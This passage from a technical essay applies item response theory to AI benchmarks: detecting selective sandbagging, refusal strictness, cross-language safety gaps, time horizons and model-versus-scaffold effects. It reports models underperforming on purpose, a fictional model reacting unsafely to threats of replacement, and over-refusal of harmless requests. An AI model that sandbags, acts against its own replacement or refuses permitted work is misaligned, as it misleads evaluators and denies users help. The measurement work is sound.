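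False alarms are a problem when sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbagged selectively, a check with these rates would probably catch that model but would also flag about ten honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to read the responses, since the cause may be a second dimension, a faulty judge or memorised items. Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to sandbag could be harder to catch than models instructed to do so.

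Person-fit analysis would not flag model D, because it usually passes the first three items and fails item 4, the hardest, as the scale predicts. Only its failure rate over many runs is unusual.

The same data can reveal whether a provider has changed the model it serves. Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 services and compared them with earlier ones on 500 items. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's responses differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6 per cent of the TruthfulQA items, when chance would have produced about 2 per cent. A score from before such a change may be a poor guide to the model that users now get.

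Individual responses contain information that ability estimates leave out. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 pairs of the 134 models on any benchmark, yet the typical pair among those 41 disagreed on 1,052 items.

### Fitting the interaction

When the checks fail, the evaluator can split the test into parts or fit a statistical model with a term for the interaction. The latent space item response model adds such a term to the Rasch model by giving every model and every item a position on a map:

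log-odds of a pass = θ + β − distance between model and item

Here θ is the model's overall level and β is the item's easiness. If θ is 1 and β is 0, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item has a 0.62 chance of passing, and one at a distance of 2 has a 0.27 chance. The same models do unexpectedly well or badly on items that lie close together on the map.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted LSIRM to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The items often grouped by their correct answer rather than by the skill they required. On a set of logic puzzles, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the opposite. Each may have given the same answer to every question, but their scores of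 49 and 51 per cent look like those of two similar models that do poorly on the task.

Keeping the interaction also improved predictions. Luo and colleagues hid some of the responses of 100 models and predicted them, starting with a baseline that gave each model a separate strength for each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map to this baseline reduced the log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, and it improved the predictions in all ten trials.

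An evaluator who suspects that the answer format is affecting scores would do better to change the format and run the test again than to subtract the estimated effect and report the corrected ranking. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer, one model fell from 396th to 814th and another, with almost the same number of correct answers, rose from 344th to 97th. They could check a similar correction on a smaller group of 17 models that they had scored both by the option letter and by the full text of the answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 before the correction for letters and at 0.88 after it, so the correction moved the ranking away from the one it might have been expected to recover.

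These are capability data, but a similar map of safety items could show whether D reacts the same way to other scenarios in which the AI is threatened with replacement. If it does, those scenarios would lie close together on the map and far from D.

Multidimensional item response theory represents the interaction through several abilities instead of distances. Each item has a discrimination for each ability:

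log-odds of a pass = *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*

where *d* sets the item's difficulty. Suppose θ₁ is safety, θ₂ is reasoning, and an item has discriminations of 0.2 and 1.5 and a *d* of 0. A model with safety 2 and reasoning −1 has a 0.25 chance of passing, while a model with safety −1 and reasoning 1 has a 0.79 chance. The less safe model does better because the item is mostly a reasoning problem.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, found real benchmarks like this. It analyzed the responses of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was for. Two main dimensions emerged, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that often appears in safety suites, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One of its questions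 requires the model to keep track of which of two people did what, so a model can fail it through confusion. WMDP, which counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. A weak model can look safe on this test because it lacks knowledge in general.

Ai2 also found that the copyright items in HarmBench were much less related to safety than the rest, and Stewart and colleagues found the same with a different pool of models. The number of dimensions again depended on the items. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning, so a reasoning dimension was almost certain to appear. The differences between kinds of refusal that Rivera and colleagues found did not emerge as main dimensions.

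The fit predicted 79 per cent of held-out responses correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the assumption that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. That baseline is weak because it does not account for some questions being harder than others. The plain average ranked models on held-out questions slightly better than the fitted abilities did. The extra dimensions are most useful for finding out why a model failed.

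### When too much is also a failure

All these models assume that higher ability never lowers performance, or at least that its effect on an item always runs in one direction. This assumption suits capabilities but not every disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value. An overcautious model fails by taking the $10, and a reckless one fails by taking the chance of $500.

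Their bilogistic model gives each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* and multiplies two logistic curves:

P(success) = *A* × 1/(1 + e^−*a*(θ − *l*)) × 1/(1 + e^−*a*(*u* − θ))

The first curve lowers the probability of success when the trait level is too low, and the second lowers it when the level is too high. The constant *A* makes the probability reach 1 halfway between the limits, and the slope *a* is steeper when the limits are close together. For an item with limits of −2 and 2 and a basic slope of 1, the probability of success is 1 at a trait level of 0, 0.90 at 1, 0.54 at 2 and 0.17 at 3. If the upper limit moves to infinity, so that no trait level is too high, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

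Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model set the limits for each item from a written rubric. A tested model's estimated trait therefore depends on the rubric and how well the language model applied it, rather than on a reference pool. They tested four traits, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, by instructing 12 models to show each trait to different degrees. For most combinations of model and trait, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more.

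Knowing which traits an item calls for also helped predict success on other tests, but only slightly. On six existing benchmarks, adding traits to a list of required capabilities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the predictor had not seen the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

Refusal has the same structure, although it was not one of the four traits. A harmful request sets a lower limit on strictness, because a model below it will comply, and a harmless request sets an upper limit, because a model above it will refuse. A single strictness scale with both kinds of item would explain why OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench rank models in nearly opposite orders. It would also show which models are too strict and which are too lenient, a difference that averaging the two benchmarks'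 scores hides.

A single scale of this kind could not describe a model that often refuses harmless requests and often complies with harmful ones. Making that model stricter would reduce its compliance with harmful requests but increase its refusals of harmless ones. Its main problem is that it does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of request, and measuring that requires a second ability parameter.

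## Deciding whether the model got worse or the prompt got harder

Translating a safety test changes both the prompts and the language each model works in. If the share of safe responses falls, the models may be less safe in the new language, or the translated prompts may be harder to handle safely. Zhang and colleagues, who found one dominant dimension in MultiJail, tried to separate these explanations with the same data. Their formula has a term for each, but the responses alone cannot determine all the terms.

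### The terms of the formula

For model *j*, prompt *i* and language *l*, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's base safety |
| δⱼₗ | The shift in that model's safety in this language |
| βᵢ | The hardness of the prompt in English |
| γₗ | The extra difficulty of the language, the same for every prompt |
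| τᵢₗ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond γₗ |
| αᵢ | The prompt's discrimination |

Suppose a model has a base safety of 2, and a prompt has a hardness of 0 and a discrimination of 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is 0.88. In another language, the model's shift might be −0.5, the language difficulty 0.3 and the specific gap (τ) 0.2. The sum is then 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1, which lowers the chance to 0.73. The gap τ is differential item functioning, but between languages instead of groups of models.

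Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero in English. Only θ and β are then left to explain the English responses, so θ is the model's safety in English, although they call it language-agnostic. If Bengali were the reference language, θ would be safety in Bengali, and the order of two models on θ could reverse even with the same responses.

The reference language also affects how we interpret individual gaps. One prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps, each in a different language. Several poor translations could explain this, and native speakers did rate two translations of that prompt as poor. But because every gap is measured against English, unusual wording in the English version could also explain it.

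### Two explanations with identical predictions

Suppose we add a constant *c* to every model's shift in Swahili and the same *c* to the difficulty of Swahili:

(θⱼ + δⱼₗ + *c*) − (βᵢ + γₗ + *c* + τᵢₗ) = (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)

The constant cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same. More prompts, runs or models would not help, because both versions would predict the new responses equally well. Setting the English terms to zero doesn't help either, because each of the other nine languages has its own constant, and the responses don't determine any of them.

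We can still compare models in the same language, because the constant cancels when we subtract one model's shift from another's. We can therefore tell from the data whether one model lost more safety in Swahili than another, but not how much of their shared loss comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

Raising a language's difficulty γ by *c* and lowering every specific gap τ in that language by *c* also leaves the predictions unchanged.

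### What anchors and priors settle

Psychometricians usually deal with such trade-offs by using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group, to line up the groups' scales. In an example from Wallin and Huang's *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), five items differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If the analyst wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor, its difference becomes 0, the others become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the second group's average ability rises by 0.8 to compensate. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, but the three sound items now look faulty and the worst item looks sound. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that bad anchors both raise false alarms and hide real differences.

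An analyst who doesn't know which items are sound can assume instead that most of them are. When all items have the same discrimination, the constant that minimizes the total size of the differences is their median. In the example, the median is 0, which recovers the original values. If three of the five items had shifted by 0.6, the median would be 0.6 and the method would treat the shifted items as normal. Wallin and Huang point out that the responses alone cannot justify the assumption that most items are sound.

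Zhang and colleagues use both approaches. Standard anchor selection, which repeatedly removes items that differ between groups, left them with no usable prompts, because a prompt could be stable in one language and shift in another. They instead took prompts with safe rates between 5 and 95 per cent, measured how much each one differed between English and every other language, and kept the 40 with the smallest average difference. A tight prior keeps τ close to zero for these anchors. For τ in general, they use a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values towards zero but allows a few to be large. With this prior, the correlation between language difficulty and the average specific gap was 0.08, compared with −0.19 under an ordinary normal prior. This suggests that the two terms no longer duplicate each other, though it doesn't show that the split between them is right.

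The anchors and the horseshoe prior restrict only τ. An anchor prompt with a specific gap of zero can still be harder in Swahili, because γ applies to every prompt. Wallin and Huang's example has no γ, so its anchors are equally hard for both groups, and any shift common to all the items counts as ability. Adding γ makes that shift ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues give no condition for separating γ from the models' average shift. They could separate the two by using prompts known to be equally hard in both languages, or by requiring the models' shifts to average zero.

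A prior can impose such a rule without anyone choosing it. Suppose every δ and γ had the same normal prior centred on zero, and the log-odds of a safe response fell by 1 in some language for all 61 configurations. Either 61 model shifts or one language difficulty could explain the fall. The prior penalises every departure from zero, so one shift is more probable than 61, and the most probable split assigns 61/62 of the fall, or 98 per cent, to the language. That share depends only on how many configurations the researchers included.

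### Results in ten languages

The 61 configurations produced 1.9 million responses across MultiJail's ten languages. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. It was also the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, the second benchmark. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected the most unsafe behaviour in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese.

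The count of 22 overstates how many models behave this way, since the Grok and DeepSeek configurations come from only five models. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16. The size of the effect also varies. They report that Grok's unsafe rate was 35.2 per cent in English and 18.8 per cent in Bengali, whereas DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3 per cent.

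Zhang and colleagues conclude that Grok has a genuine deficit in ability, because its non-reasoning configurations have the lowest base safety and mostly positive shifts outside English. The comparison with other developers is sound, because Claude and GPT models tended to have negative shifts, and adding a constant to every model's shift in a language would not change the differences between them. But whether Grok's shifts are positive depends on where zero is set. If the Bengali prompts were easier to refuse, Grok's shift in Bengali could be zero, and the Claude and GPT models' loss of safety in that language would be larger than it now appears.

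#### Checking for incomprehension

A model that doesn't understand a prompt may give a useless answer that the judge scores as safe. Zhang and colleagues had another language model check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension and found them in 2.2 per cent. Correcting for these responses changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages.

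This makes obvious incomprehension an unlikely explanation. Partial incomprehension is harder to rule out, because any refusal of a harmful request counted as genuine under the check's instructions. A model that recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest of the request would have passed. Asking models to restate each request in English before answering might catch more of these cases, though the extra instruction could change how they respond.

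#### Translation quality

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts. They found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable problems, together 11 per cent of the total. Six of the prompts with the most extreme specific gaps were severely mistranslated. Their harmful meaning had been lost or changed, so a model could answer what looked like an ordinary question.

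Across all the prompts, though, translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in τ. Both findings can be true, because a few bad translations can produce very large gaps without accounting for the many moderate ones. The native speakers also found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an institution that doesn't exist in their country, in 12 of the 30 extreme gaps they examined where the translation was perfect.

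The 1 per cent figure describes why some prompts shift more than others within a language, so it is not evidence about the trade-off between γ and δ. If translation had made every Bengali prompt harder by the same amount, that effect would be in γ or δ and would not show up in the correlation with τ.

#### Prediction

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicts hidden responses. When they hid random responses, the full formula had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.888 without τ and 0.896 for each prompt's safe rate in that language. When they hid an entire language, the formula scored 0.875, so hardness and base safety carry over well to new languages. None of the baselines used each prompt's average safe rate in the other nine languages, which would have been a more demanding comparison. When they hid all of one developer's models, the formula scored 0.834, lower than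 the 0.863 for the simple rate for each prompt and language.

We can't use any of these scores to choose one split between δ and γ over another, because fits that differ only in the constant *c* make the same predictions and so have the same AUROC.

#### The judge in each language

The judge may also be less accurate in another language, which would look like a change in the models or the prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two human evaluators on about 30 responses per language. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.96 in English. It was 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, where the evaluators relied on machine translation, but between 0.73 and 0.80 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers read the responses. The samples are small, but the perfect scores may partly reflect details lost in machine translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM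 Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested the judge separately. A language model scored two models' responses in ten languages, human annotators checked its verdicts, and the organisers measured how often the annotators and the judge disagreed.

### Assigning every difference to ability

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, resolve the trade-off by assuming that a question is equally difficult in every language. They study knowledge, not safety, and ask whether models know more about a culture when questioned in its own language. Their Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty and each language model a separate ability for each language and type of question. The difference in a model's log-odds of a correct answer between two languages on the same question is then exactly the difference between its two abilities.

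A fictional example shows how much depends on this assumption. Models E and F answer the same harmful requests in English and in a second language. E's safe rate falls from 88 to 62 per cent, and F's from 73 to 62. In log-odds, E falls from 2 to 0.5 and F from 1 to 0.5. One analyst assumes that both languages are equally difficult, as in *The Masked Advantage*. Another assumes that the models' own shifts average zero.

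| Quantity | Equal difficulty | Shifts average zero |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in E's safety | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shift in F's safety | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Extra difficulty of the language | 0 | +1.0 |
| Predicted safe rates in the second language | 62 and 62 | 62 and 62 |

The first analyst would report that both models became less safe and might recommend more safety training in that language. The second would report that the prompts became harder and that F became safer, and might order new translations. They agree only that E lost 1.0 more than F.

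Individual questions often seem to differ in difficulty between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) estimated difficulties separately for each language from the answers of about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested whether the rest differed in difficulty from their English versions. Difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3 per cent of the tested items in MGSM, a set of translated arithmetic problems, and for 31.8 per cent in Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test. The Global MMLU figure for Swahili was 69 per cent.

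Global MMLU also supplied the culture-neutral questions for *The Masked Advantage*. Shifts in both directions may largely cancel out when a test has many questions, so the ability estimates could still be roughly right. Dhar and colleagues' method would not detect a shift that affected all the questions equally, because they used anchors to line up the languages.

The main result of *The Masked Advantage* needs a weaker assumption. Across 13 languages and about 80 models, estimated ability on culture-neutral questions was higher in English in every case the researchers display, by 0.79 on average. Results on culture-specific questions were mixed. The researchers subtracted the neutral gap from the culture-specific one to remove general proficiency, and found an advantage for the local language in 98 per cent of cases. In French, for example, the average gap relative to English was −0.37 on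 neutral questions and +0.42 on culture-specific ones, a difference of 0.79. If French made both kinds of question harder by the same amount, the subtraction would remove that too.

But the two kinds of question were translated in opposite directions. The neutral questions began in English, while the culture-specific ones began in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the local-language scores on neutral questions and the English scores on culture-specific ones, and both effects increase the apparent local advantage. If each translation lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3, that would account for 0.6 of the 0.79 in French. Native speakers checked the English versions of the culture-specific questions, and the researchers removed the weaker translations, which should reduce this effect, though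 even a faithful translation can be harder to answer than the original.

### Evidence from outside the pass rates

To tell whether the model got worse or the prompt got harder, an evaluator needs information about the prompts or the models from outside the table of responses. Bilingual experts can judge whether a translated request is as clear and as plainly harmful as the original. Prompts that pass this check make better anchors than prompts selected for similar pass rates, because the experts' judgement doesn't depend on how the models responded. The experts may still miss features that affect models but not people, such as unusual spelling.

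Another test is to translate the prompts back into English and run them again. If the safe rate returns to its English level, the translation probably preserved the request, and the loss comes from how the models handle the other language. If the rate stays low, the translation probably changed the request. People would need to check a sample, since a good translator may repair an error when translating back into English.

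Evaluators can also keep the prompts fixed and change the model. *The Masked Advantage* includes five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. On culture-neutral questions, the adapted models' gap relative to English was on average 0.35 smaller than that of general models in the same language, though a gap of 0.42 remained. All the models answered the same questions, so the 0.35 reflects a difference between models, while the remaining 0.42 could come from the models or the translations. Because the adapted models also differ from the general ones in other ways, testing one model before and after training in the language would show more directly how much of the gap that training can remove.

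## Explaining difficulty and ability by recorded features

A fitted difficulty shows how hard a prompt is for a set of models, but not why, and it is available only for prompts that models have already answered. Explanatory item response theory instead predicts each prompt's difficulty from its recorded features, such as its length, its language or whether it contains a threat. It can also predict a system's ability from features such as its base model and scaffold.

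### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The linear logistic test model is a Rasch model in which the difficulty of item *i* is

*b*ᵢ = *c* + *w*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + …

Each *x* records whether, or how strongly, the item has a feature, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The constant *c* is the difficulty of an item with none of the features. Ability is likewise a sum of effects for the base model, the scaffold and any other recorded part of the system.

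Suppose an evaluator has fitted such a formula to a large collection of agent scenarios, where a pass is again a safe response. The constant is −2.0. A goal conflict adds 1.0 to the difficulty, a threat to replace the AI adds 0.8, and a colleague to whom the AI can report concerns subtracts 0.5. A new scenario with all three features has a predicted difficulty of −2.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.7. If the base model contributes 0.6 to ability and the scaffold −0.3, the system's ability is 0.3. The predicted log-odds of a safe response are then 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1.0, or a probability of 0.73, which the evaluator can calculate before any model has run the scenario.

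The original version of the model assumes that the features account for all of an item's difficulty. Because they rarely do, analysts usually add a residual for each item. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 1, the safe rate would fall between 50 and 88 per cent in about two thirds of new scenarios with these features. That is a wide range for one scenario, though the errors would partly cancel over a whole test.

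Feature weights suit AI data in one respect, because estimating them requires many varied items instead of many models. When there are few models, each item's own difficulty is uncertain, but every item that contains a threat helps to estimate the weight for threats.

The weights are the same for every system, so the formula would predict that model D reacts to the threat in the same way as A, B and C. To represent D's actual reaction, the evaluator has to add a weight for the threat that applies only to D. In the fictional matrix, the threat raised the log-odds of unsafe behaviour by 2.6 for D and by about 0.55 on average for the others, so D's extra weight would be about 2.

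### Rated demands

Researchers have to choose which features to record. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) provides rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 and above", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

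Because the rubrics supply the difficulty scale, one model's results are enough to estimate its ability. To measure knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating, calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average accuracy but would not change this figure. Adding other models to the study would not change it either, whereas in an ordinary Rasch fit, changing the reference pool can shift the whole scale.

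The scale depends on the rubrics and on the language model that applied them. The curves also include an artificial data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the weight in the fit. This point matters most for strong models that often succeed at the highest level, because their estimated abilities lie beyond the range of the questions.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models to predict the model's results on individual questions, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Each classifier combines many decision trees, so it is more flexible than a weighted sum. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.84 (guessing scores 0.5) on new questions from the same benchmarks. The average fell to 0.81 on held-out tasks and 0.75 on held-out benchmarks. A language model they also fine-tuned on the question text did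 equally well on new questions but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

None of the 18 demands concerns safety. An evaluator would need new rubrics for features such as how much a scenario rewards an unsafe action or how clearly it forbids one. The trait limits of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, which a language model also set from written rubrics, are a step toward such measures.

### Prediction from text and task files

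Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, do not use rubrics. They use a language model to turn each question into 4,096 numbers and fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from them. They call the method amortized because evaluators collect the answers needed to train the formula once and can then apply it to any number of new questions. On 22 datasets, including the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, the predicted difficulties fitted held-out data about as well as difficulties estimated from models' answers. However, the 4,096 numbers have no individual meaning, so evaluators can use the formula to predict that a new prompt will be hard but can't get from it a reason that a person could check.

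For coding agents, the text of a task leaves out much of what affects its difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied four benchmarks in which an agent works in a code repository or a computer terminal. They fitted Rasch difficulties, then predicted them from the task statement, the state of the repository, the tests that decide whether a submission passes, and the reference solution. Language models rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. On every benchmark, ratings based on all four sources predicted results better than the text-based method of Truong and colleagues.

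| Item features | New items, known benchmarks | New benchmarks | Same test without item features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rated demands, Zhou and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Text of coding tasks, method of Truong and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.78 | not tested | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| 15 rated features of coding tasks, Ge and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.73 (new items), 0.57 to 0.64 (new benchmarks) |

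All the figures are AUROCs, but readers can't compare them directly, for the reason shown in the last column. Zhou and colleagues scored the predictions for each model separately, so knowing the model's average was no help. Ge and colleagues pooled the results of many agents, so a predictor given only the agents' overall strengths already beats guessing. With difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results, their Rasch model scored between 0.91 and 0.95. The 15 ratings therefore still leave out much of what makes a coding task hard, and most of it when the benchmark is new.

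### Human time and human ratings

A simpler feature is the time a person needs to finish the task. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses it to define a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The usual calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, which makes it an explanatory item response model with a single feature. If each doubling of human time lowered the log-odds by 0.5, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 0.73 chance of solving a fifteen-minute task and a 0.27 chance of solving a four-hour task.

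*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and the curve predicted better in cross-validation. It was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

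Evaluators are also running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update to its time-horizon work, adds in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Human time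 alone does not capture this difference, because a coding task and a design task that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

Other human measures of difficulty do worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted Rasch difficulties to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and compared them with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of questions and answers. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Neither measure tracked difficulty consistently across benchmarks. Reasoning steps correlated at −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge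 and reasoning.

Despite the weak correlations, the Rasch difficulties predicted the accuracy of models that had played no part in the fit. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models on them. The models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. Largely the same questions are hard for different models, but human measures of difficulty don't capture this shared pattern.

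Task range is probably part of the reason human time predicts difficulty for METR while human ratings predict it so badly here. METR's tasks run from minutes to many hours, while the questions in one benchmark are often of similar size. Even human time predicts little within a narrow band, as Fithian's flat stretch shows. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier study that used item response theory to estimate difficulty from models' results and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Human time has no obvious counterpart for a scenario such as item 4, since the safe action may take a single step.

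Language models' difficulty ratings can't simply replace human data either. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam, which have official difficulties based on students' answers. The best models put the questions in roughly the right order but systematically underestimated how hard they were. An evaluator who uses ratings should check them against answers from the group whose performance she wants to predict, whether people or models.

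### Splitting an agent's ability between model and scaffold

On leaderboards for coding agents, each entry is a language model inside a scaffold. Ge and colleagues give every model and every scaffold its own ability and add the two:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − *b*

The sum makes it possible to join leaderboards that share hardly any agents, because the same models and scaffolds appear separately in many of them. It also predicts results for a model and scaffold that nobody has run together, provided that each appears elsewhere in the data. For such combinations, the AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks. Predicting from each task's average success rate instead gave 0.85 and 0.84.

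Ge and colleagues also compared the sum of model and scaffold abilities with an ordinary fit in which every agent has its own ability. The ordinary fit's AUROC on held-out results was higher by at most 0.005, and they conclude that the two abilities add without any interaction between particular models and scaffolds. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because using the larger of the two abilities instead of the sum lowered the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified only from 0.939 to 0.937. Task difficulty accounts for most of the AUROC, so AUROC is not very sensitive to how the two abilities combine.

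Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tests the sum directly by adding a third term:

ability of a run = model + scaffold + pair

The pair term covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained for that combination. Each term has its own variance, as in generalizability theory. The additive formula is the special case where the pair variance is zero. Bulut fitted the model to 166 public runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and to 143 runs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, most of which had five attempts per task.

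| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model per run | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed part | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The figures are shares of the variance in ability. The large scaffold share in the top row comes mostly from how models and scaffolds were paired. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run only one model. Suppose an agent's ability is 2 above average, and its model and scaffold appear nowhere else. The agent's results fit any split equally well, such as 1.5 from the model and 0.5 from the scaffold, or the reverse. The software therefore uses the variances it estimated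 for the whole leaderboard and assigns about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a crossed part of each leaderboard, in which every model had run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had run at least two models. For SWE-bench Verified this left ten models and ten scaffolds, so the shares are imprecise, with intervals of 54 to 93 per cent for models and 2 to 39 per cent for scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better crossed, and its shares are nearly the same in the full data and the crossed part.

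Terminal-Bench also allows a check against a fixed scaffold, because its makers ran many models in the same one, Terminus 2. Bulut removed those runs, estimated each model's effect from runs in the other scaffolds, and compared that estimate with the model's ability in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both figures.

On both leaderboards, removing the pair term made the fit significantly worse, so the abilities of the model and the scaffold don't strictly add. On SWE-bench Verified, the term was typically 0.54 in log-odds, enough to move a success rate from 50 to 63 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 per cent, with one company's agent. GPT-4o solved only 26 per cent of tasks with that agent, but 38 to 39 per cent with two other scaffolds. The pair term also includes differences between versions of a scaffold and variation from run to run, so not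 all of it is true interaction.

The data can also be wrong. Bulut found two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6 per cent, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Including the two runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

For practical predictions, the departure from a simple sum is small. When Bulut held out runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in other runs, the predicted success rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Using the average of the same model's other runs as the prediction gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold added little or nothing. When only the model or only the scaffold appeared in other runs, the error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

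I would not assume these shares hold for safety tests. In Gringras's experiment, the map-reduce scaffold made one model look much less safe and another look much safer. An additive formula assigns map-reduce the same effect on every model, so it would be badly wrong for at least one of these two.

### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

A feature's weight describes how much harder items with that feature tend to be, given the other recorded features. Adding the feature to an item may change its difficulty by quite a different amount.

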